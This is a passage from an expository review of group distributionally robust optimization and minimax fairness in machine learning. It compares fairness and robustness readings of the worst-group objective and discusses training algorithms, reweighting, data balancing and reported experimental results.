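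The cap makes more sense as insurance than as fairness. Suppose three groups have risks of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.20 under one model, and 0.36, 0.36 and 0.20 under another. With k = 2, the two highest risks average 0.35 under the first model and 0.36 under the second, so the designer chooses the first. This is reasonable for an operator who is confident that no group will supply more than half her cases. If the aim is fairness, however, the group at 0.50 is just the kind the maximum was meant to identify. Someone who shares Buchak's view that the worse-off deserve extra but not absolute weight could defend fixed weights for each rank. Those weights would express a moral judgment, so no forecast of the future mix could show them to be wrong.

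### Splitting and merging groups

The maximum depends on how the designer divides the cases into groups, but not on how large each group is. Each group's risk is an average over its own cases, so 56 waterbirds on land can determine the maximum as easily as several thousand landbirds in forests.

Suppose the minority in the running example consists of two halves. Under Model 1, both have a risk of 0.50. Under Model 2, the first has a risk of 0.10 and the second 0.50, so the minority average is 0.30, as before.

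| | Majority | First half of minority | Second half of minority | Largest, minority undivided | Largest, minority split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

When the minority is one group, Model 2 is clearly better than Model 1 on the worst-group objective. When each half of the minority is its own group, the two models tie, although nobody's risk has changed. If Model 3 has a risk of 0.30 for both halves, it beats both models under this second grouping, despite having the highest average loss of the three.

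Splitting a group can raise the maximum but cannot lower it, because at least one part must have a risk as high as the whole group's average. With a single group, the worst-group objective is the same as ERM, and with a separate group for each case, it is the highest loss on any one case. Capping the weight on each case turns this last objective into conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction of cases with the highest losses, which requires no group labels.

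Under the robustness reading, a group is worth splitting if the shares of its parts can change independently. If the two halves of the minority always arrive in equal numbers, the minority's risk under Model 2 is 0.30 in every possible mixture, and the operator has no reason to split the group. She does have a reason if the second half might one day supply most of the cases.

The fairness reading has no equally simple test. People in the second half face a risk of 0.50 under Model 2, and the lower risk of 0.10 for others in the same official category does not help them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that group criteria do not account for inequality within a group, and that people at the intersection of two groups may fare badly even when the criteria hold for both. This is a reason to use finer groups, though Rawls's worry about a chaos of competing claims is a reason to limit how finely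 they are divided.

Losses are also hard to measure on small groups. If a model's true error rate on a group is 30%, an estimate from 56 cases will typically be wrong by about six percentage points. When a designer compares many such estimates, the largest will often belong to a group whose sample happened to overstate its error rate. Sagawa and colleagues put only 50% of MultiNLI's examples in the training set, compared with about 90% in the standard split, partly so that they would have enough cases from the rare groups to measure accuracy on them.

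### Robustness inside a fairness problem

Someone who chooses her groups for reasons of fairness may still not know what cases their members will bring in future, or even who the members are. She then has a robustness problem within each group, separate from any uncertainty about the groups' shares.

*Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning* (2020) separates fairness from robustness by comparing three versions of a method for training one model across many devices. The first minimizes the worst-case loss under a change in the data but has no fairness constraint, so it does not guarantee fairness. The second adds a fairness constraint with uniform weights, which should hold while the data stay the same but fail after an unknown shift. The full method requires the constraint to hold after a shift as well.

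Another approach keeps the maximum over groups and adds a second worst case within each group. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) replace each group's risk with its highest expected loss over all distributions close to that group's data. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. They then train the model to minimize the largest of these losses.

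This can change which model someone would choose if they care only about the worst-off group. Suppose Model 2's success with the minority depends on features that may change, so that its minority risk could rise from 0.30 to 0.55, while Model 1's could rise only from 0.50 to 0.52. If the majority's risks stay lower than these, a cautious designer would choose Model 1, regardless of the minority's share of cases.

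Konti, Shen and colleagues tested their method on census records of 47,621 people, predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000. They used six groups, each combining a race (white, black or other) with an income outcome. The smallest group had 501 people. Every level of education was equally common in the training data, but the test data had the original distribution, so the mix of people within the groups differed between the two. Over ten runs, average accuracy on the worst group was 8% for ERM, 56% for group DRO and 61% for the new method. The last two results varied by about four and six points, so the difference between them is weak evidence of an improvement.

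A second test gives more support. The researchers varied the proportion of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. Worst-group accuracy was around 40% to 45% for group DRO and 60% to 63% for their method. But this is still one dataset, and they reported their method's accuracy at the best robustness setting they tried.

In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) study how to audit a classifier for fairness when the data may change. They measure gaps between groups, such as a difference in the rate of positive predictions, rather than the worst group's loss. Their uncertainty set excludes any change to a person's group or correct label. They prove that every distribution in the set has the same shares of groups and labels as the original data, so only the other features can vary. In group DRO, by contrast, the shares vary and the cases inside each group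 stay the same.

Group size matters in their audit, even though it has no effect on the maximum. One of their results certifies that the gap will stay below a chosen limit if the limit is at least

(measured gap) + (proportion of cases near the decision boundary) / (share of the smaller group).

Here "near" means close enough that a permitted change could reverse the prediction. Suppose the measured gap is zero and 2% of all cases are near the boundary. With two groups of equal size, the auditor can certify that the gap is at most 0.04. If the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, she can certify only that the gap is at most 0.20, because the vulnerable cases might all belong to that group and make up a fifth of it. The same amount of change in the population can do more damage to a small group, even though its claim is no weaker.

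The measured gaps are unreliable even when the population doesn't change. Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from eight datasets and found that the gaps varied widely, especially in the data on home-equity credit applications. On that dataset they trained 10,000 classifiers, each on a fresh sample, and compared the estimates with the gap in the full data. Their worst-case estimate was usually higher than the full-data gap, which is the direction of error a cautious auditor would want.

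Sometimes the uncertainty is about who belongs to the group. Survey respondents may hide their religion or sexual orientation, and a company may guess people's social class from their postcodes. Wang and colleagues show that if a designer trusts such labels and satisfies a fairness constraint for the recorded group, the violation for the true group is at most the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If the errors do not change the group's overall share, the distance is at most the fraction of true members who are recorded as non-members.

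The same reasoning applies to error rates. If Model 2's error rate on the recorded minority is 0.30, and the records misplace 10% of the true minority without changing its share, the true minority's error rate could be as high as 0.40.

Wang and colleagues propose two ways to guard against this. One requires the fairness constraint to hold for every distribution within the possible distance of the recorded group. The other uses a small dataset with both true and recorded labels to estimate how the two are related, then considers every assignment of people to groups that fits those estimates. The recorded category can be a different kind of thing from the true one. For example, country of residence could serve as evidence about the language someone speaks at home.

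They tested both methods on census data for 48,842 people, again predicting incomes above $50,000. The constraint required the classifier to identify high earners in each racial group at a rate no more than five percentage points below the overall rate. To add noise, they randomly changed the recorded race of 10% to 50% of people. A classifier trained to satisfy the constraint on the recorded groups did so at every noise level, but its violations on the true groups grew as the noise increased. Both robust methods kept the average violation at or very near zero.

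This protection raised the error rate. With the true labels, a classifier could satisfy the constraint with an error rate of 14.6%. With 20% of the labels wrong, the error rate was 20.0% for the first robust method and 15.7% for the second, and with half of them wrong it was about 22% for both. Roughly a quarter of the people in the census data earn more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong about 24% of the time. It would also satisfy the constraint perfectly, because it would identify no high earners in any group. At the highest noise level, the robust classifiers were therefore of little use, since their error rate was only about two percentage points lower than that.

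A less cautious approach averages over the uncertainty about membership instead of planning for the worst possible assignment. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) gives each example a probability of belonging to each group and weights its loss by these probabilities. An example with a 70% chance of being in the minority counts as 0.7 of a minority case. The method still minimizes the largest group loss, and it becomes ordinary group DRO when all the probabilities are zero or one. It relies on the probabilities being accurate.

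Lokhande and colleagues plan for the worst assignment when some group labels are missing, but use population figures to limit it. They keep every known label and consider only ways of filling in the rest that bring each group's share close to its known share. Without this limit, the worst assignment might create a tiny "minority" made up only of the model's most serious errors. Census figures putting the real minority at 10% of the population would rule out that assignment. Evidence about shares can therefore help someone who wants to be fair to the minority work out who may belong to it, without changing how much the minority's loss counts.

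## How the objective is trained and what the group weights mean

A designer can compare finished models by their largest group risks. Training is harder because the model changes at every step, and the group with the highest risk may change with it. Sagawa and colleagues handle this by alternating between updating the model and updating the group weights. The resulting weights mean something different depending on whether the objective is read as fairness or as robustness.

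### The training game

The algorithm works like a game between two players. One changes the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss, and the other changes the group weights to raise it. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, giving every group the same chance, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on that example and multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small positive number that controls how fast the weights move.
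3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to one again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose η is 0.1, the majority and the minority each start with a weight of 0.5, and the first example comes from the minority and has a loss of 0.50. The minority's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.05, or about 0.526, and renormalizing brings it to about 0.512. These small changes accumulate. If the losses stayed at 0.10 for the majority and 0.50 for the minority, after 100 draws from each group the minority's weight would be e⁴, or about 55, times the majority's.

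In practice the losses change, because a higher weight makes the model improve on the minority. The ratio between two groups' weights stops changing only when their losses are equal. If one group's loss stays below the others', its weight shrinks towards zero.

An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the group with the highest average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their method updates the weights gradually and adds less than 5% to the training time. They prove that it converges when the loss is convex, meaning that averaging the parameters of two models never gives a higher loss than the average of the two models' losses. In that case, the gap between the trained model's worst-group loss and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps.

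Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, improve on this guarantee by drawing groups in proportion to their weights instead of with equal probability. The improvement is at least proportional to the square root of the number of groups, and they prove that no algorithm can beat their best rate by more than a constant factor. Both guarantees apply only to convex losses and to the parameters averaged over all steps. They do not cover the neural networks in the best-known experiments, whose losses are not convex.

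### Why the first experiments needed regularization

In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with group DRO on the bird photographs, celebrity faces and sentence pairs described earlier. They trained the networks first with default settings, then with either a strong penalty on large parameters or early stopping. Both are forms of regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

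| | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, default | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, default | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With default settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The networks had enough parameters to memorize the training set, and they classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly whether they were trained to minimize average loss or worst-group loss. A model with almost no loss on any training example is nearly optimal for both objectives. The networks failed only on new photographs, because they had memorized the few blond men in the training set without learning to recognize others.

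The strong penalty kept the model from memorizing the training set, so it had to misclassify some training examples, and the objective determined which ones. On CelebA, ERM misclassified most of the rare group, giving a worst-group training accuracy of 40.4%, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. Because the penalty also narrowed the difference between training and test accuracy, the improvement also appeared on new photographs.

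Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO gained 17 points there without added regularization. Many models can fit the same training data perfectly, and changing the group weights during training may affect which of them training produces.

The contrast between 21.3% and 84.6% also overstates the benefit, because the strong penalty made ERM worse. Compared with ERM's best result in the table, group DRO with the penalty improved worst-group accuracy by about 25 points on Waterbirds and 46 on CelebA. These gains are still large, and with early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was at most three points below ERM's.

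Even with regularization, small groups had a larger gap between training and test performance. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss and minimized the largest value of

(training loss of the group) + C/√n,

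where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the designer tunes. Statistical bounds on this kind of gap usually shrink with the square root of the sample size. With C = 2, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to the loss of a group of 3,498, so training continues to favour the small group after the raw losses have become equal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. At C = 4 the correction for Waterbirds was too strong, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

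The adjustment for group size corrects an estimate, though it may look like a preference for minorities. Both defences of the worst-group objective concern losses on future cases, and training loss understates these most for small groups. If a designer had reliable estimates of future losses, she would have no reason under either defence to adjust for group size.

### What the final weights mean

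A small convex example shows what the weights represent. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, t, between 0 and 1. The majority's risk is t², and the minority's is (1 − t)² + 0.2. No setting of t can remove the 0.2, perhaps because the minority's recordings are noisier.

If the minority's share of the data is q, the average loss is lowest at t = q. ERM with a 10% minority therefore sets t to 0.1, which gives a risk of 0.01 for the majority and 1.01 for the minority. The worst-group objective sets t to 0.6, where both risks are 0.36. ERM would choose the same model if the minority made up 60% of the data, so the weights in the training game settle at 0.4 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority.

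On the robustness reading, these weights are a forecast of the mix of cases. Konti and colleagues describe each possible list of weights as a possible distribution of groups at deployment. Statisticians would call these weights least favourable, because a designer who knows the mix and prepares for it as well as possible expects the highest loss under this forecast. If the designer knows the share q and chooses the best t for it, the expected loss is 1.2q − q², which is 0.11 when the minority makes up 10% of cases, 0.36 at 60% and 0.20 at 100%. The 60% mixture is hardest to prepare for because no single setting suits both groups, while an all-minority population is fairly easy because the designer can ignore the majority. Once the model is finished and can no longer be adjusted to the mix, its worst mixture is always a single group.

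An operator doesn't have to believe this forecast to train on it. She may have good evidence that the minority's share is near 10% and still train as if it were 60%. The weights are the group mix she is guarding against. If she finds 60% absurd, she should shrink the uncertainty set. If she caps the minority's share at 25%, the cautious setting would be t = 0.25.

Even on the fairness reading, the group weights do not seem to measure the strength of people's claims. If a minority has 10% of the population and 60% of the weight, it has 6 units of weight per unit of population, while the majority has about 0.44, so each minority member counts 13.5 times as much as each majority member. If the minority's recordings were as clear as the majority's, the 0.2 would disappear, the weights would become equal and the ratio would fall to 9, though only the quality of the recordings had changed. And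 a group whose loss is below the maximum gets a weight of zero, although its members still have claims on the model.

Someone who gives the worst-off absolute priority should therefore see the weights as a by-product of that principle. Anyone who instead thinks a minority member's loss should count, say, twice as much as a majority member's should fix the weights in advance and accept the resulting losses.

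The weights are also useful on either reading because they show how much the worst-off would gain from a small improvement for each group, with 0.6 for the minority and 0.4 for the majority. If better microphones reduced the minority's unavoidable loss from 0.20 to 0.19, the lowest achievable worst-group loss would fall from 0.360 to about 0.354, which is 0.6 of the improvement. An equal reduction in the majority's loss would lower it by about 0.004, because the designer could then move t further towards the minority.

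### Matching the result by reweighting the data

In the example, ERM on suitably reweighted data gives the same model as the worst-group objective. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights always exist when the loss is convex and the sets of models and mixtures satisfy some technical conditions. They exist because the order in which the designer and an adversary choose does not change the loss. In the example, the loss is 0.36 whether the designer chooses t first or the adversary chooses the mixture first.

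The result can fail without convexity. Suppose only three models are available:

| | Majority risk | Minority risk | Largest group risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The worst-group objective selects Model C, but no reweighting of the groups does. Model A's weighted average loss is at most 0.30 when the minority has at most half the weight, and Model B's is below 0.30 when the minority has more than half. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6 but every choice of weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

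The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, but Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, show that part of the equivalence still holds. If no small change to the parameters lowers the worst-group loss, then for some choice of weights the weighted average loss is flat at that point. The point could still be a peak of the weighted loss instead of a valley. They argue that large networks seldom encounter strong peaks during training, and that the usual group DRO algorithms cannot converge to one. They conclude that, in practice, running such an algorithm differs little from minimizing the average loss on a well-chosen mixture of the groups.

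Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse, that any model that minimizes a weighted average of the group risks also minimizes the largest value of (group risk − a constant for that group), for suitable constants. In the running example of Models 1, 2 and 3, ERM chose Model 1, with risks of 0.10 for the majority and 0.50 for the minority. With these risks as the constants, Model 1 scores zero for both groups, while Models 2 and 3 score above zero for the majority. A designer who chooses Model 1 has in effect accepted a loss of 0.50 for the minority. Słowik and Bottou think it is better to state such constants openly than to leave them implicit in the mix of the training data.

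Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is about as hard as solving the original problem. Many designers give every group equal weight instead. In the example with the adjustable t, equal weights lead to t = 0.5 and a minority risk of 0.45, compared with 0.36 at the best t. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method on held-out validation data and compared worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal weights and 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal weights did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal weighting seemed to put too much emphasis on the rarest group.

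Reweighting also needs regularization. *Achieving Group Distributional Robustness and Minimax Group Fairness with Interpolating Classifiers* notes that, with long enough training, the weights stop affecting classifiers that fit the training data perfectly. The paper proposes a modified loss that lets a designer trade off accuracy between groups even with such classifiers.

### When ERM already protects the worst group

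Sometimes the weights make no difference because ERM already gives the lowest possible worst-group loss. *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) proves that this happens when both a function in the model class can identify a case's group from the input and the class is expressive enough to combine a separate rule for each group into one model. For example, a decision tree can first split on the group and then apply that group's rule.

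The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the ERM solution did worse on some group than the best available rule for that group. The designer could then build a model that uses the better rule for that group and the ERM solution for everyone else. This model would have a lower average loss, which is impossible because ERM minimizes average loss. ERM therefore does as well for each group as a model trained for that group alone.

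If the inputs reveal group membership for only some people, the result holds for those people. For example, if a function can pick out 80% of the minority without including anyone else, ERM does as well on that 80% as the minority's own best model.

Singh and colleagues also prove the result for ERM models that make the best possible prediction for every input, under a different condition: the group adds no information about the correct answer once the input is known. Mohri and colleagues' example of two groups with the same input meets neither condition, because the input does not reveal the group and the correct label depends on the group. The example with the adjustable t does not meet the expressiveness requirement, because both groups have to share one setting.

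When ERM is optimal for every group, it is also optimal for every mixture of groups, so reweighting adds no protection against a change in the mixture. Reweighting cannot improve fairness either, because no other model in the class has a lower loss on any group. The worst-off group's loss may still be high, however, and its members could reasonably ask for better data or a different kind of model.

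The theorems concern losses on the training data, so they do not contradict the results on Waterbirds and CelebA. On those datasets, ERM kept the worst group's accuracy high on the training data but not on new images. Singh and colleagues suggest that this kind of overfitting may be less severe in data with fewer features, and in their experiments ERM remained minimax on the test sets.

### Group DRO against simpler methods

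In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked whether the training game was necessary. Their simplest alternative was to discard examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest one, then train by ERM. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. They also tested on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, with groups that depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or a gender. They compared the methods by worst-group accuracy, trying 50 combinations of settings for each.

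| | ERM | Discarding data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

MultiNLI was the only dataset on which group DRO was clearly better than balancing. Idrissi and colleagues think this is because the misleading cue, negation words, occurs in only a small part of the dataset, about 7% of the pairs. Discarding data therefore removes many useful examples to correct a mild problem, while group DRO can shift the weights by a smaller amount. ERM also did much better than in 2019, when its tuned accuracy was 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Part of group DRO's original advantage therefore seems to have come from the settings used for ERM.

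Discarding data was also about seven times faster and barely depended on regularization. However, all the methods needed group labels to choose their settings. When the researchers chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 points for discarding data and by 15 for group DRO.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for one kind of linear classifier, discarding data to equalize the groups lowers the worst group's error when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

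In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that group balance also explains the success of last-layer retraining, a newer method that takes a network trained by ERM and retrains only its final layer on separate data. The method had improved worst-group accuracy even when the separate data seemed as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues found no improvement over ERM when the two datasets had the same balance of groups, and large improvements when the separate data was better balanced. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the method worked because of a geometrical property of the network's internal features.

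In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that, with few exceptions, neither balancing nor group DRO improved on ERM for any group of patients. They predicted deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions from the records of 212,140 Stanford patients and two smaller intensive-care datasets, grouping patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. The result fits Singh and colleagues' theorem, since the Stanford models were flexible networks that received age, sex and race as inputs.

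When Pfohl and colleagues grouped the Stanford patients by age to predict deaths, group DRO made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. The measure of loss may be part of the reason. About 4% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44, and cross-entropy tends to be higher when deaths are less rare. The oldest patients can therefore have the highest loss even if the model is no worse than usual at telling which of them are at risk. Variants of group DRO that corrected for the death rate worsened predictions the least.

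Pfohl and colleagues warn that their large datasets and flexible models may hide benefits that would appear with less data or more extreme imbalance. They also had too few patients in some groups to detect small differences. They recommend collecting more data on badly served groups, or more informative data.

In the 2025 experiment on census data by Konti and colleagues, group DRO did far better than ERM on the worst group, while a broader method that guards against all distributions near the training data reached an accuracy of only 3%. This setup favored group DRO because the groups depended partly on income, which the model had to predict. The inputs therefore did not fully determine the groups, so the conditions under which ERM is already minimax did not hold.

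Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO on images with scarce data and very strong misleading cues. Methods that used explanations of the model's decisions generally did better. The most consistent one added altered images to the training data to break the link between the cue and the label. The validation sets had too few minority examples to choose settings reliably, which is a serious problem for group DRO because it depends heavily on regularization. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a model that was already biased instead of using it from the start, so the comparison is not quite a test of the original method.

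*STaR-DRO* (2026) tests a variant of group DRO on the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The variant reweights only groups with excess loss. Ordinary group DRO reduced losses compared with standard fine-tuning, and the variant reduced the loss per group by a further 34% on average. These results are for validation loss and were reported by the variant's own developers.

Group DRO is now more a standard baseline than a method of choice. It is most promising when the groups have reliable labels, the model cannot fit all of them well, and equal weights would overcorrect, as on MultiNLI. In other cases, a designer can reasonably start with a well-tuned ERM model and balanced data. If both approaches give the same group risks, neither fairness nor robustness is a reason to prefer the more complicated algorithm.

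### Choosing a model by lottery

A designer could toss a coin to choose between Model A, with group risks of (0.10, 0.50), and Model B, with group risks of (0.50, 0.10). Each group's expected loss before the toss is 0.30, which is lower than the largest group risk of either model and lower than the 0.35 that Model C gives both groups. But whichever model she releases, one group will have a risk of 0.50.

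The lottery's worst-group risk is 0.30 if the designer averages over the coin toss before taking the maximum over groups, and 0.50 if she takes the maximum for each outcome of the toss and then averages. If the loss were convex, she would not need the lottery, because a single model with the average of the two models' parameters would have a risk of at most 0.30 for each group. Lotteries can therefore be useful in the same non-convex cases where reweighting can fail.

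The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when giving a benefit to one person is exactly as good as giving it to another, tossing a coin between them is better than simply choosing one, because the coin gives both a fair chance. He was objecting to Harsanyi's theory, which implies that the coin is no better. By Diamond's reasoning, if the two groups are the same size, a designer who tosses a coin treats them more fairly than one who simply releases Model A.

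Diamond's argument is persuasive when somebody has to lose. The losing group cannot complain that the designer favoured the other one, because it had an equal chance of winning, and that chance was real, unlike the imaginary gamble behind Rawls's veil. But if Model C was available, the group's members can still complain that their risk is 0.50 when Model C would have given everyone 0.35. Equal chances do not show that the higher risk was acceptable. Someone who thinks fairness depends on what people actually suffer should choose Model C, and someone who thinks it depends on their prospects can choose the lottery.

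The designer can avoid some of this conflict by drawing a model for each request instead of once. A person who uses a speech recognizer hundreds of times would then have an average loss close to 0.30, whichever group she belongs to, but this wouldn't help a patient who receives a single diagnosis.

For an operator who wants insurance, the coin at first looks ideal. If the minority's share of cases is q, her expected loss before the toss is

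0.5 × (0.10 + 0.40q) + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.40q) = 0.30,

whatever q is. This calculation assumes that q is the same whichever model she releases. Suppose the models are spam filters and the groups are two kinds of message. Once spammers discover which filter is in use, they can send the kind it handles badly, and the operator's loss rises to 0.50. Drawing a filter separately for each message restores the protection, as long as the spammers cannot predict the next draw.

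## What happens to the groups that are not worst off

The worst-group objective ranks Models 2 and 3 of the running example equally, although Model 3 is worse for the majority and no better for the minority. An operator also has reason to prefer Model 2, because its expected loss is lower under every mix that includes any majority cases. The objective therefore needs another rule for groups whose loss is below the maximum.

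### Minimax Pareto fairness

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) treats each group's risk as a separate quantity to minimize. One model dominates another if its risk is no higher for any group and lower for at least one. The models that no available model dominates are Pareto-efficient and form the Pareto front. In the running example, Models 1 and 2 are on the front, but Model 3 is not, because Model 2 dominates it. A minimax Pareto fair model is one on the front whose highest group risk is as low as possible. Model 2 is the minimax Pareto fair model in this example.

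A weaker efficiency condition would not exclude Model 3. Park, Vlaski and Hanzo (2025), in *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization*, reject a model only if another is better for every group. They prove that a model that passes this test and has equal group losses also minimizes the largest loss. Model 3 has equal group losses, and it passes the test because Model 2 is no better for the minority. Model 3 does minimize the largest loss, as the theorem implies, but a designer who looked only for equal losses and a pass on this test could end up with it.

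Even when every group's risk is convex, a minimax solution can leave the majority worse off without helping the minority. *M²FGB* (2025), a paper on a minimax method for decision trees, claims that in convex settings a minimax solution never hurts a privileged group unless the unprivileged group gains, but this is true of only some minimax solutions. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, t, between 0 and 1, the majority's risk is t², and the minority's is 0.30 whatever t is. Both risks are convex. The majority's risk is 0.25 when t is 0.5 and zero when t is 0, but the largest group risk is 0.30 either way, so both are minimax solutions. In the training game described earlier, the majority's weight would shrink towards zero, so training could stop improving t too early.

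Martinez and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called APStar. It assigns each group a weight and trains a model to minimize the weighted average loss. It then finds the groups whose risk is at or above the lowest worst-group risk reached so far, moves some weight towards them and trains again. The shifts get smaller as long as new models fail to improve on the best one. Every group keeps some weight, so a model that dominates another also has a lower weighted average loss. Each model APStar considers is therefore efficient, provided that training finds the true minimum.

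The same paper explains why some groups have higher risks than others. With unlimited data and no restriction on the class of models, the risk of each group under an efficient model is the sum of two parts:

(lowest risk any model could achieve on the group) + (cost to the group of sharing a model).

The first part comes from noise in the group's cases, and changing the weights cannot reduce it. The second part depends on how far the model's predictions are from the best predictions for that group. For cross-entropy, this second part is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

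In an example from Mohri and colleagues, the label is always 1 in the first group and 1 half of the time in the second. If the model gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, the first group's loss is 0.288, all of it from sharing a model with the second group. The second group's loss is 0.837, of which 0.693 is noise and 0.144 comes from sharing. Lowering the probability to 1/2 removes the 0.144 but raises the first group's loss to 0.693. No model can do better for the second group, because its remaining loss is all noise.

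Sharing a model doesn't raise any group's risk if either of Singh and colleagues' conditions holds: the input reveals the group, or the group adds no information about the label. The Pareto front then shrinks to a single point at which every group has its lowest possible risk. The groups' risks may still differ because some groups are noisier than others. A designer can remove that gap only by finding better inputs or by making some group worse off.

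### Outcomes used as groups

Martinez and colleagues tested their method by predicting, from clinical notes, which intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age (adult or senior), ethnicity (white or nonwhite) and outcome (survived or died). The smallest group contained 0.4% of the patients and the largest 57%. The table gives average accuracy over five splits of the data into training and test sets.

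| | Average over patients | Average over groups | Worst group | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 61.9% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Balanced sampling | 79.4% | 77.5% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax Pareto fair | 76.2% | 78.3% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| The same, then equalized | 72.4% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

Balanced sampling, which draws every group equally often, produced most of the improvement in the worst group. The minimax method added about six points for that group but lowered average accuracy over patients by three points.

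Martinez and colleagues defined groups partly by outcome, which is odd, because ordinary training did badly on patients who died. A classifier's accuracy on those patients is the proportion of deaths it predicts, and its accuracy on survivors is the proportion it correctly predicts will survive. Minimizing the worst group's loss therefore forces the classifier to balance missed deaths against false predictions of death, even though deaths are much rarer than survivals.

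Most of the large gains from Martinez and colleagues' method seem to depend on how the groups are defined. When they grouped people in census data by gender alone, worst-group accuracy was 80.5% for ordinary training of a linear model and 81.0% to 81.5% for versions of their method. On images of skin lesions, where ordinary training had shown no significant discrimination by age or race, they grouped the images by diagnosis. The worst group's squared-error score (lower is better) fell from 1.38 to 0.56, while the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.49.

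Defining groups partly by the correct label is common. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a toolkit for fair classification, notes that minimax methods form their groups by combining the label with attributes such as ethnicity or gender. Singh and colleagues' theorem helps explain why this matters. It gives two conditions under which ERM already protects the worst group, and neither holds when the label is part of the group's definition, except in the easy case where the input reveals the label.

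It is less clear that a group defined by its outcome is entitled to better accuracy. A patient arriving in intensive care doesn't know whether she will die. Suppose 10% of patients like her do. One classifier correctly identifies 99% of survivors and 20% of deaths, and another correctly identifies 75% of both. For every 1,000 such patients, the first misses 80 deaths and raises 9 false alarms, while the second misses 25 deaths and raises 225 false alarms. She should prefer the second only if a missed death is at least about four times as bad for her as a false alarm. That may well be true, but it is a judgment about how bad each error is, and a designer could weight the errors accordingly in the loss.

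Outcome groups make more sense for robustness. The death rate may rise if the hospital begins to admit sicker patients, and the method guards against this as long as the patients who die resemble those who died before. It also guards against a mixture in which every patient dies, which an operator would be sensible to leave out.

### Levelling down

The last row of the table shows the minimax model after it was adjusted to make accuracy more equal. The gap between groups fell from 17.1 points to 11.4, but the average over groups also fell, from 78.3% to 72.3%, and the worst group did slightly worse. These figures cannot all describe one test set, because eight groups whose average is 0.3 points above the lowest can be at most 2.4 points apart. The worst-group figure and the gap were presumably averaged in different ways over the five divisions of the data. Whatever the exact gap, the adjustment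 made groups worse off without helping the worst one. Martinez and colleagues leave the choice between the two models to policymakers.

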